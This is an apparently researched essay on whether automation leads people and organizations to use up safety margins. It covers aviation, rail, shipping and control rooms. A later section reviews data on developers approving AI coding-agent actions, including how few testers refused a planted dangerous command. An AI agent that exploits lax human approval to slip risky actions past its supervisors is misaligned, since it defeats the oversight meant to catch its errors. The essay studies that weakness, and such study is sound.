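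Stephen Casner and colleagues got a different result in 2014 with 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the airplane was mostly intact, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. This is closer to what went wrong on Air France 447, where the crew never worked out what was happening. However, the study's sample was small, and the pilots in the simulator were not in danger.

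Both studies concern practice with automation switched off, not with envelope protection lost. An Airbus pilot who disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand maintains manual flying skills, but the airplane is usually still in normal law, which prevents a stall. BEA therefore recommended training in every control law and regular practice in recovering from stalls at high altitude.

In 2013, the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, and its 2022 guidance on managing the flight path treats manual flying as a skill that needs regular use. Since 2019, U.S. airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings. However, practicing manual flying on ordinary flights leaves pilots with less attention for other tasks.

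### What uneventful flights could show

Airbus's own statistics show a much lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents for airliners with envelope protection than for the previous generation. This makes it very unlikely that risk compensation by pilots has cancelled the whole benefit, but a large benefit can hide some compensation, as with stability control in cars. The newer airplanes also have better displays and more reliable equipment, so envelope protection does not explain the whole difference.

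The accident reports are not enough to measure how much pilots compensate, because they have no comparison group. Suppose investigators found that half of the crews in stall accidents had been counting on the protection. If half of all crews also count on it during ordinary flights, then counting on it has not made a stall accident more likely. If only one crew in twenty does, the crews that count on it are 19 times as likely as other crews to have such an accident.

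A few reports describe more ordinary flying. In one, from FlightGlobal, an A320 crew switched off the autopilot during a descent but forgot the flight director, the display that shows a pilot where to point the nose. This kept the engines at idle, in a mode where they would not speed up as the airplane slowed until the low-speed protections acted. British investigators said that crews are "accustomed to the speed protections" the automation gives them. This suggests that reliance can make pilots slower to notice a falling speed, but again, nobody had decided to fly with less margin.

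Inspectors see very little of what happens on uneventful flights. BEA calculated that the French authorities checked about one Air France flight in 4,000, and crews tend to follow procedures more closely when they know an inspector is watching. Before 2009, Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew from earlier incidents that ice could block the speed sensors. Because no airplane had strayed far from its path, they considered the risk under control, and they missed that crews were repeatedly not using the procedure meant to control it.

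Flight recorders could fill some of this gap. Airlines could count how often airplanes come close to the protection threshold on normal flights, and check whether this becomes more common as pilots spend longer on protected types. They would still need to ask the pilots why, since the data would look the same whether a pilot flew too slowly because he trusted the protection or because, like the captain over the Hudson, he thought he was flying faster than he was.

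## Do organizations use up the margin that automation gives them?

Organizations often use part of the safety margin that automation gives them, and this can happen without anyone becoming careless. Managers may respond to safer equipment by cutting staff, moving traffic closer together or raising output. Some plan this openly and limit the risk they will accept. Organizations' use of the margin is harder to measure than drivers' because companies seldom leave some crews unchanged for comparison.

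### How a staffing cut offsets a safety gain

Cost pressure, which in Rasmussen's model pushes work toward the safety boundary, gives managers a reason to treat a new device as a replacement for a person. Suppose a train driver makes 1,000 serious slips in a million trips, and a second crew member catches 80 percent of them, so 200 get through. The railroad then installs a device that also catches slips. It can keep both people, or it can let the device replace the second one:

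| Share of slips the device catches | Slips that get through with two people and the device | With one person and the device | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 300 | 171% |
| 80% | 40 | 200 | 100% |
| 90% | 20 | 100 | 44% |

The driver is equally careful in every row. If the device is exactly as good as the second person, the staffing cut uses up the whole safety gain. With a better device, some of the gain remains, and with a worse one, the railroad ends up less safe than before.

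The figures assume that the device is no more likely to miss a slip that the second person also missed. They also leave out the second person's other work, such as setting hand brakes.

Railroads face this choice with track inspection as well as with crews. The World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026) argues that automated inspection could greatly increase safety if used alongside human inspectors, but that CSX is using it to cut jobs instead. The site is openly hostile to the company, but its point about using both is sound. Even with fewer human inspections, the track could still be as safe as before if the machines find as many dangerous defects as the inspections they replace.

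### The law of stretched systems

David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study how people work with complex machines, call this pattern the "law of stretched systems". The law is that people stretch every system to its capacity and use each improvement to work at a new intensity and pace. They took the idea from Larry Hirschhorn, an organizational consultant. *Going Solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) quotes Hirschhorn's version, "every system always operates at its capacity", and applies it to hospitals.

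Nuclear power plant operators use the phrase "going solid" when a pressurized vessel loses its cushion of steam and fills with water. A small disturbance can then cause a large change in pressure. A hospital gets into a similar state when every intensive-care bed is full, because one patient who leaves late can delay an operation elsewhere in the building.

Taken literally, the law is false. Factories run below capacity in a recession, and grid operators hold generating capacity in reserve. A defender could reply that the factory will eventually reach full capacity or that the reserve is part of the grid's normal work, but then no observation could count against the law. Critics of Wilde likewise complained that his target level of risk could not be tested.

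A narrower version of this claim can be tested. Before new equipment is installed, researchers would have to define capacity and predict how much of the improvement the organization will use and by what date. They would then compare sites that got the equipment early with similar sites that got it later. If output per worker rose no faster at the early sites, the prediction would have failed there.

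Such a test would also have to measure safety separately from output. If a new signaling system halves the risk of each train journey and the railroad runs twice as many trains, the railroad has stretched its system and the expected number of accidents is unchanged, but passengers are still safer on every trip.

### Faster ships in fog

Marine radar is the classic example of a safety device that organizations used to go faster. Before radar, a captain in fog had to slow down or stop, because he could not see other ships until they were close. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that radar let ships keep up their speed in fog, and that pressure to stay on schedule gave captains a strong reason to do so.

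The best-known case is the collision of two passenger liners, the *Andrea Doria* and the *Stockholm*, off Nantucket in July 1956. Both had radar, and each crew saw the other ship on it. The *Andrea Doria* was traveling through fog at nearly 22 knots, only slightly below its normal speed, and the *Stockholm* was making about 18. Ships approaching head-on at those speeds close the last mile in 90 seconds. The officers misjudged each other's course, and 51 people died.

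The collision shows how radar could encourage speed, but we cannot tell from one accident how often it did or whether radar prevented more collisions than it caused. Total collision counts are not enough either, because ships became larger and sea lanes busier while radar was spreading.

Figures from the Strait of Dover suggest that radar alone was not enough. The International Maritime Organization counts 60 collisions there from 1956 to 1960 and 16 in a similar period twenty years later, after governments had introduced separate lanes for ships going in opposite directions. The drop is good evidence that the lanes helped, but it does not show how much of radar's benefit was lost because ships sailed faster.

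The international collision rules of 1972 require every ship to keep to a safe speed, and they list the limitations of radar among the things a captain must consider. They do not give a figure for safe speed or acceptable collision risk, so a shipping company can gradually use up its margin without exceeding a preset limit.

### Halving the distance between airplanes

Aviation regulators did set a figure when they moved airplanes closer together. Altimeters work out height from air pressure, which changes less with each foot at high altitude. For decades, controllers therefore kept airplanes 2,000 feet apart vertically above 29,000 feet. Once altimeters and autopilots had improved, regulators cut this to 1,000 feet, beginning over the North Atlantic in 1997. The new standard applies from 29,000 to 41,000 feet and effectively doubled the capacity of that airspace, according to AviationHunt's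 *The Ultimate Guide to RVSM Continued Airworthiness*. (RVSM stands for "reduced vertical separation minimum".)

The target, set by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, is that total risk should not exceed 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. No more than half of that may be technical risk, which comes from airplanes failing to hold their height accurately. The rest is operational risk, which arises when, for example, a pilot climbs without clearance or a controller loses track of an airplane's level. Regional agencies estimate both from height measurements, traffic samples and reports of airplanes at the wrong level.

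Recent estimates vary by region. AAMA's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Jakarta and Ujung Pandang Flight Information Regions* (2026) estimates a total of 2.17 fatal accidents per billion flight hours for Indonesian airspace in 2025, less than half the target. For the Middle East, MIDRMA's *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026) also finds the risk well below the target. But the risk in the Pacific exceeded the target in 2024, according to PARMO, the agency that monitors the region. Airplanes there spent 880.5 minutes at the wrong level in 90 reported incidents, an average of nearly ten minutes each.

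Equipment now accounts for a small part of the risk, at least in Indonesia, where technical risk was 0.147 per billion hours and operational risk was 2.03. Regulators had justified the closer spacing with better altimeters, but the closer spacing also made human errors more dangerous. An airplane 1,000 feet from its proper level used to be another 1,000 feet from the next level in use, but now it can be at the same height as another airplane. The Civil Aviation Authority of Malaysia's *Elevated Risk of Mid-Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025) warns specifically about coordination errors between neighboring control units.

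A target per flight hour also permits more accidents as traffic grows. At exactly the target level, a region with 20 million flight hours a year would have a fatal accident about once every ten years on average. If closer spacing allowed traffic to double, the region would average one about every five years and still meet the target.

Researchers are already studying whether to halve the distance again. *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry* (Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues, 2025) considers airplanes that measure height by satellite instead of air pressure, and finds that 500-foot spacing could in theory meet the target "by a small margin". That calculation covers only technical risk, and the paper notes that satellite signals can be jammed or faked. *Analysis of the wake vortex encounter risk under reduced vertical separation* (Bauer and Koloschin,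 2025) separately examines the risk from the turbulence that airplanes leave behind them. The law of stretched systems would predict such a proposal, although nobody has yet approved it.

### From three pilots to two, and then to one

Many airliners of the 1960s and 1970s carried a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems from a separate panel. Manufacturers then automated much of this work and designed cockpits for two pilots. Pilots' unions objected, and President Reagan appointed a task force, which concluded in 1981 that safety did not justify requiring a third crew member.

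Fatal accident rates continued to fall after new airliners stopped carrying flight engineers. If losing the engineers made flying more dangerous, other improvements more than made up for it. The newer airplanes also had better engines, navigation and warning systems, so we cannot tell from accident rates how much safer they might have been with a third person watching.

To reduce the number of pilots on long flights, manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise while the other sleeps. Air France 447, for example, carried three pilots so that one could rest while two stayed in the cockpit.

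The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German research centers to find out whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, surveyed pilots, interviewed people in the industry and ran two simulator experiments. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

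The researchers' three main concerns were the loss of cross-checking, undetected illness, and grogginess after sleep. In one simulator scenario, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot came back and they worked through the decision together. Software can check some predictable tasks, but the researchers had found no replacement for a colleague who can question any decision.

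A colleague also notices when a pilot falls ill. In an earlier simulation, noticing took about 90 seconds on average. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors were not yet as accurate as a human, particularly when a pilot was only partly incapacitated. An algorithm that looks for illogical control inputs would have little data in cruise, when a pilot may make no control inputs for a long time.

The sleeping pilot cannot take over immediately, because people can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. The experimental procedure kept the waking pilot out of decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants had difficulty following it. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to put on an oxygen mask. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because pilots take one a little more than every two hours on average and the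 planned rest period was two and a half hours.

In a more favorable result, crews whose rest period had recently been cut short handled a simulated engine fire as well as crews whose rest had not been cut short. However, the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, and few pilots took part. The manufacturers also had not supplied details of the systems they planned to use. The study therefore shows that nobody has yet made the case for equivalent safety, but it does not rule out that a future cockpit could achieve it.

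In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). The agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025). IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, argues that automation should make a two-pilot crew safer and cannot make up for removing one of the pilots.

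Rutten and colleagues expected no significant savings for airlines unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they saw no sign of that. If regulators later relaxed the limits, crews could lose some of their protection against fatigue as well as the second pilot in the cockpit. Separate reviews of the two changes could easily miss their combined effect.

### One-person train crews

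The average American train crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s as technology changed, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (11th Cir. 2026). Now an engineer usually drives the train, while a conductor supervises the crew and handles unusual problems. Some railroads have reduced the crew to one person.

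Regulators began to look closely at train crew size in 2013, after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed. Later that year, an oil train hit a derailed grain train in North Dakota, and having more than one crew member helped keep the fire from spreading. Such cases suggest what a second crew member can do, but they do not give an accident rate.

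The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum of two crew members per train in 2016 and withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying that accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. The data were weak evidence that one-person crews were as safe, because most trains had at least two people aboard and the one-person operations may have been on easier routes. A court overturned the withdrawal in 2021, and the agency adopted a two-person rule in 2024.

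The rule has exceptions. Smaller railroads can run one-person trains without prior approval if they notify the agency, meet certain safety requirements and, in most cases, carry no hazardous materials. The largest railroads need special approval, for which they must submit a risk assessment and show that the operation will be "as safe or safer" than with two people. They must then report safety data every year. The original proposal set a much vaguer standard, requiring only that the operation be "consistent with railroad safety".

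The railroads sued, arguing that the agency had no data showing that one-person crews are less safe. FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule* cites an industry estimate that one-person crews would save $264.7 million over ten years, so the railroads had a financial motive. On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule 2–1, holding that an agency can act without conclusive statistics if it explains its reasons. Courts defer heavily to agencies on such questions, so the ruling does not establish that two-person crews are safer.

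The regulator still holds this position. BLET, a union of locomotive engineers, praised the Trump administration for defending a rule written under the previous administration. First Coast Railroad had applied for approval by April 2026, and Georgia Central Railway has filed a similar petition for two routes, according to PolicyRisk's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026). A bill introduced in Congress in September 2025 would repeal the rule, according to Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025).

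The rule sets the number of people per train but not the amount of freight they are responsible for. The agency adopted it partly because some freight trains are now nearly three miles long. A railroad that cannot remove the conductor can still move more freight per worker by making its trains longer, so the same two people have more to inspect when something goes wrong.

### What would count as evidence from a control room

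Train and airline crews are only a rough guide to the operators of a power grid, a chemical plant or a data center. A closer case would be a control room whose owner installed AI control and then cut staff or raised output. Showing compensation would require records of staffing, output and safety margin before and after the installation. It would also require some reason to think that the AI led to the change, because companies also cut staff when demand falls or money is short.

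Public accounts of AI control may not show whether an organization has used up the margin that automation gave it. In 2018 Google announced that AI was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centers and saving about 30 percent of the energy. The savings could have come from more precise control, from running the equipment closer to its limits, or from both. The energy figure alone doesn't show which of these happened or whether the number of operators changed.

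### When is it right to use the margin?

Using up a margin can be the right choice. Extra space between airplanes makes flights use more fuel and causes delays, and a crew member whose work a machine does equally well could be more useful elsewhere. If regulators had insisted on keeping every safety gain from better altimeters, airlines would have had higher costs on every crowded route. Even so, the people in charge may not have known how much margin they were using.

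Judging whether an organization has used up the margin requires a stated safety target and a clear comparison. In the table above, a device that catches 90 percent of slips lets one person run the train with half as many undetected slips as the old two-person crew. But a two-person crew with the same device would let through only a fifth as many as one person with it. The one-person train is therefore "as safe or safer" than the old crew, but far less safe than a two-person crew with the device. The two-person crew with the device seems the right comparison if the device is already on the train when the railroad applies to remove the conductor.

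A target is of little use unless someone measures the remaining margin. *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, warns that counting breaches of the separation rules is becoming a less reliable way to show that risk is under control. The count can stay at zero while an organization moves steadily closer to the limit.

There must also be a way to restore the old margin if the measurements turn out badly. Controllers already restore the 2,000-foot separation around any airplane that can no longer hold height accurately enough. It is less clear what would make regulators restore it for a whole region. The Pacific has kept the 1,000-foot standard despite exceeding its target, so in practice exceeding the target is a reason to look for the cause but does not automatically bring back the wider separation.

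Reversing a staffing decision can take much longer. For about forty years, the FAA let some Cessna Citation business jets designed for two pilots fly with one. It withdrew these exemptions in September 2026 after widespread violations of the operating conditions and fatal accidents (*FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets*, 2026). The decision affects roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, 2026), and their owners now need a second pilot for flights that one used to handle. A railroad that had let its conductors go would have to recruit and train new ones before returning to two-person crews.

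## Do findings about drivers apply to professional operators of infrastructure?

Findings about drivers' attention probably apply to professional operators, but findings about drivers' speed apply much less. Operators of power grids, chemical plants and air traffic control centers have the same reasons as drivers to check reliable automation less often, and their procedures and supervisors do little to prevent it. Operators have less freedom than drivers to work faster, and less to gain from it. Both conclusions are tentative because most of the experiments used students.

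### How the two jobs differ

A control-room operator usually meets two of Hedlund's four conditions for compensation, because she notices the automation and it makes her work easier. She differs from a private driver mainly in her motive and her freedom to act:

| | Private driver | Control-room operator |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to change pace | Chooses her speed from moment to moment | Demand, traffic or a production schedule sets most of the pace |
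| Personal gain from going faster | Arrives sooner | Usually little, though her employer may gain |
| Speed of feedback | Feels the car respond at once | Waits seconds to hours, and may see nothing when a margin shrinks |
| Procedures | Traffic laws, loosely enforced | Written limits and procedures |
| Recorded actions | Few | Most |
| Supervision | Usually none | Colleagues and a shift supervisor |
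| Training | A driving test, perhaps decades ago | Formal qualification, often with refresher training |

Some professionals are exceptions. A plant operator with a production bonus gains from running the plant harder, and a taxi driver, though a professional, is as free to hurry as a private driver.

Nearly all of these differences restrict what an operator does, not what she pays attention to. The control-room log records that she approved a change, but not whether she read the instruments first. Even if she has no wish to finish sooner, she may be glad to put less effort into watching a controller that hardly ever fails, particularly if the phone is ringing. Slow feedback could make this worse, because an operator can check too little for months before anything goes wrong, whereas a driver who follows too closely may soon get a fright.

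### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed the same for one group, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the other.

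After about 20 minutes, the group with constant automation was substantially worse at noticing what the automation had missed. High reliability alone does not explain this, since some people in that group had consistently poor automation. Perhaps its steady performance let them get into the habit of checking less, while the other group kept finding reasons to check again.

In a second experiment, participants had nothing to do except monitor. They noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So the complacency in the first experiment seems to have come from dividing attention between tasks, as a driver with lane centering does when she picks up her phone. Control-room operators also have other work, such as phone calls, paperwork and planning for the next shift, and their automation's reliability is usually steadier than the simulator's. Reduced checking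 is therefore the finding most likely to apply to them.

However, the malfunctions must have been frequent, because the researchers measured detection in half-hour sessions. An operator may wait months for a serious failure, and the second experiment does not show that she would stay alert that long, even with nothing else to do.

### More automation, harder recoveries

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Automation has a higher degree if it does more of a task or takes over a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of only analyzing the situation. Onnasch's team found that a higher degree generally improved performance while the automation worked and worsened it after the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

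In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a computer that guides surgeons during an operation. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) Surgeons should work faster and more accurately with a highly automated guide than with a simpler one, but their performance should also suffer more if the highly automated guide fails.

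The 2014 analysis measured these relationships with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The average correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was 0.51. For performance after a breakdown, when people had to do the task by hand, it was −0.34, but only nine of the studies measured this. These averages show how consistently performance rose or fell with the degree of automation, not by how much. The correlation could be the same whether operators were two seconds slower or two minutes slower.

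Performance after a breakdown fell most sharply when automation went from analyzing information to choosing actions. For studies that included this change, the correlation was −0.90. This fits the idea that people keep track of a process better if they still have to decide what to do, but only two of those studies measured recovery from a breakdown.

### Does expertise protect people?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that both novices and experts become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Both groups also showed automation bias, which leads people to miss problems that a decision aid fails to flag, or to follow its advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals. A second person in the control room may therefore not be a safeguard if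 both people rely on the same screen.

Other researchers doubt that the laboratory results apply to expert work. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 analysis used anyone other than students. One of the four found that airline pilots performed better with more automation, but it did not measure how they coped when they had to take over. Of the four, only a study of air traffic controllers measured this, and it found no significant effect of automation on recovery, workload or anything else it measured. This is too little evidence to show either that professionals are immune or that they behave like students.

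Jamieson and Skraaning then looked for the lumberjack effect in a simulated nuclear control room. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report on licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope plant simulator, with different amounts of help from a computerized procedure system. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what the plant was doing, improved instead of getting worse. The expected effects on workload and on performance during a failure did not appear.

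Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because a valve in the plant failed to close while the computerized procedures kept working. More help from a working computer might well make it easier to deal with a stuck valve, but it does not follow that crews would notice if the computer displayed a wrong step.

That objection seems right, and it means we can't learn much about complacency from the experiment. The reply also criticizes the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important instead of what those readings currently were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' own ratings suggested that more automation did leave them less involved, although people can misjudge how involved they are. The researchers had only eight crews in each condition,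 so they could have missed a real difference.

Wickens and colleagues accept that it "remains an open issue" whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex real work. Air France 447 showed that trained professionals can fail badly when automation hands back control, but most crews who faced the same malfunction coped. Expertise could plausibly help people recover even if it does not make them check more often, and experiments that measure only recovery or only checking will miss this difference.

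### Bainbridge's ironies

Operators can lose their ability to recover from failures even if they take no extra risks. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this follows from how engineers decide what to automate. They automate the parts they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must watch the automation and take over when it fails, which usually happens when conditions are abnormal and the process is hardest to control.

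Automation also takes away the practice that would prepare her for this. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, while beginners tend to overshoot and correct. An experienced operator who has only monitored the process for long enough may lose this skill and perform like a beginner again. Her knowledge of how the plant behaves also becomes harder to recall if she rarely uses it. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants were "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

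Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing when she takes over. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over from automation within a minute has to make decisions with much less information. The automation may also have been correcting for a fault until it no longer could, in which case she sees the problem only when it is already out of control.

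Bainbridge doubted that operators could watch automated systems more closely, citing research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because they can copy numbers without noticing what the numbers mean. They also cannot check every decision of a computer that works faster and considers more variables than they do. Making the computer fail more often to keep them alert would not help, because they would stop trusting it.

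Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impractical. The better the automation, the more training they may need, because they get so little practice on the job. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

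Her paper is mostly argument, with a handful of studies and examples from process plants, but it has held up well. In a much later review with the same main title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch credits her with anticipating problems that went on to cause accidents, and considers the ironies still unresolved. Her argument applies more strongly to control rooms than to cars, because a plant operator may go a year without controlling the process manually, while most drivers still steer and brake by hand every day.

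Operators sometimes resist losing their skills. At one automated plant that Bainbridge knew of, the operators switched the process to manual control at night unless managers were present. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skill. Operators who do this are overriding automation that works, which is the opposite of complacency.

### Do workers take more risks when they feel protected?

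Workplace tests of risk compensation are less convincing than the research on attention. Stetzer and Hofmann (1996) argued that accident totals cannot settle the question, because people compensate as individuals, and that earlier studies of individuals had not asked how risky a situation felt to them. In two studies of judgments and decisions, they found modest support for Peltzman's view that people offset part of a safety gain by taking more risk. People did not return to their original level of risk, which Wilde's theory predicts they would. However, these judgments and decisions may not match what a tired operator with a schedule to meet would do at work.

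Two simulations come closer to physical work. In one, described in Purdue University's *With so much safety training, hazard abatement and personal protective equipment*, 33 students with at least a year of construction experience fitted shingles to a sloping roof section on the floor of a virtual-reality room that made it seem about 20 feet up. One group had only a hard hat, gloves and knee pads, a second also had a fall-arrest system, and a third had a guardrail as well. With more protection, the students moved closer to the edge and leaned farther over it. Roofing Contractor's *Roofers Take More Risks When Using Additional Safety Gear* reports that risk-taking rose by up to 55 percent.

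The experiment does not show that people return to a target level of risk, which is how one of the researchers explained the result. A roofer near a guarded edge may still be much safer than one farther back with no protection, and the students could not fall. The experiment suggests that some people use physical protection when they can see it and are free to move around, which fits Hedlund's conditions. Control-room operators usually have less freedom and less to gain.

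The second experiment is closer to a power company's work. In *Effect of Time Pressure and Cognitive Demand on Line Workers' Risk-Taking Behaviors*, Pooladvand, Kiper and colleagues had 33 students move live power lines in virtual reality. The students worked first at their own pace, then with ten seconds less than they had needed, and then with the shorter time and a memory test. They earned extra pay if they finished. Their overall performance fell by 13 percent under time pressure and by 42 percent with the memory test added.

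The researchers attributed this to students relying too much on their safety equipment. But the power lines had complete insulation in all three conditions, so the experiment had no unprotected group for comparison. The performance score also combined safety with finishing on time and memory test results. The experiment is therefore better evidence that pressure harms performance than that protection makes people take risks.

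This gives only weak grounds for predicting that control room operators will deliberately speed up. If a plant runs faster after a safety improvement, its managers are more likely than its operators to have caused the change, either by deciding on it or by offering a bonus.

### People who supervise AI agents

Software developers who use AI agents are a large, newer source of evidence about professionals. A coding agent writes and runs software to complete a user's task. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, examined how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to let it act automatically.

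The Decoder reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used the agent about 750 times did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users, according to Blockchain News. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's messages.

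Anthropic concluded that the experienced users had stopped reviewing each action and instead let the agent work until they saw a need to step in. This would be a change in how they monitored the agent rather than plain neglect, since they would probably have interrupted less if they had stopped paying attention.

But more interruptions do not necessarily mean more oversight. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she has less need to interrupt. Suppose an agent asks for approval ten times in a turn and its user refuses 3 percent of requests. She will refuse at least one in about 26 percent of turns. If she then switches to automatic approval and interrupts in 9 percent of turns, she is stepping in far less often. The ten requests are made up, but the 3 percent refusal rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Among Anthropic's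 staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, although the agent may also have needed less help.

The experienced users may also have been unusually heavy users who were willing to trust the agent from the start. The data on automatic approval covered accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Anthropic also suggests that some users were just changing a setting that had never suited them.

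None of these figures measures whether people catch the agent's mistakes. In a later experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused it early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests.

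This looks like the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found in their simulator. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who had got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasize how badly people perform.

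Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of requests to take an action. They could still be checking carefully, because someone who checked every request perfectly would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. They may be saving their attention for the decisions where it matters most, though they may also reject a plan because they want something else.

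Developers are a useful comparison for operators because both supervise automation as part of their job. But developers are more like drivers in that they choose their own pace, benefit from finishing sooner and can often undo a mistake. A grid operator cannot undo a blackout, so she may be more careful about what she approves.

### What is missing from control rooms

None of these experiments followed professional operators for months as they got used to new automation, or measured the safety margins they kept before and after. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a grid operator with a better controller would hold less power in reserve, or how quickly she would change. We also don't know whether operators who initially check less go back to checking more after a failure, or for how long.

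Researchers could start by repeating the student experiments with professionals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did this for common control-room tasks, running three experiments with novices and then testing the findings on formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. A similar study of complacency would need to have the automation give a wrong instruction after enough uneventful shifts for the crew to rely on it.

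It would also need automation that learns. In the 1993 simulator experiment, the automation's reliability stayed constant or changed on a schedule the researchers set. The participants' actions could not alter it, whereas an operator who stops correcting a learning controller may change what the controller does next.

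## What does a learning controller conclude when the operator does not intervene?

Many learning controllers treat an operator's inaction as approval. Inaction is good evidence that she finds the controller's choice acceptable if she is watching closely and can easily override it. It is very weak evidence if she is busy or looking elsewhere, but the controller's records look the same in both cases.

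### A house that counted silence as satisfaction

In the 1990s a learning controller ran the lights, heating, fans and hot water in a former schoolhouse near Boulder, Colorado. Mozer, in *The Neural Network House*, gave it two goals, to keep the occupants comfortable and to save energy. Either would have been easy alone, since the controller could have held the house at 70°F all day or switched everything off. To combine them, Mozer expressed both in dollars:

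average cost = average over time of (discomfort cost + energy cost)

The energy cost came from the gas and electricity the house used. The discomfort cost arose only when an occupant changed a setting by hand, and Mozer used a "misery-to-dollars" factor to convert it to money. In one method, he tried to estimate this factor from the productivity people lost when the controller ignored their wishes.

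The lighting controller initially assumed that occupants had no preference, so it left a room dark when someone entered. If the occupant turned the light on, the controller recorded a discomfort cost and chose the lowest brightness on the next visit. If the occupant turned it up, the controller tried a brighter setting the following time. It found the lowest brightness the occupant would accept within three or four visits. After that, it occasionally tested a dimmer setting. If nobody complained, it lowered its estimate of that setting's discomfort cost and eventually treated the dimmer light as the best choice.

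A controller that counts discomfort only when the occupant overrides it can settle on a setting she often dislikes, even if its arithmetic is correct. Suppose a dimmer light saves 1 cent an evening and each override counts as 10 cents of discomfort. The controller will choose the dimmer light as long as the occupant overrides it on fewer than 10 percent of evenings. If she finds it too dim on 30 percent of evenings but changes it on only a quarter of those, she overrides it on 7.5 percent of evenings, and the controller keeps the dimmer light.

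In simulations of the heating, Mozer's controller had lower combined costs than three alternatives. But simulated occupants cannot show whether real people who do not intervene are comfortable. Assuming that they are was also safer in the house, because an occupant can see that a room is dim. The power-grid operator cannot feel the reserve fall from 1,000 to 900 megawatts, and the lights stay on at both levels.

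### Learning to be good enough

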